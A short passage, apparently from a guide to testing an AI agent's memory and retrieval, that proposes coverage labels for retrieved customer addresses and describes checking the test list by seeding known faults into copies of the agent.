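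Retrieval results should have their own short coverage list. The list can reuse the four labels for retrieved addresses (latest, earlier, someone else's or none) and add one for searches that return several addresses. If the latest address came first in every test, the tests haven't shown how the model handles a worse result. The tester can supply the missing combinations directly through recorded retrieval, without searching for a history that produces them.

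The tester can check whether the list is worth using by inserting known faults into copies of the agent. One copy might overwrite the customer's address after a remark about a relative, another might leave a deleted note in the search index, and a third might store addresses without dates. The tester then runs the 90 histories and 90 random ones of similar length on each copy, with the same number of repetitions. If the random histories expose as many faults, the list needs different conditions.
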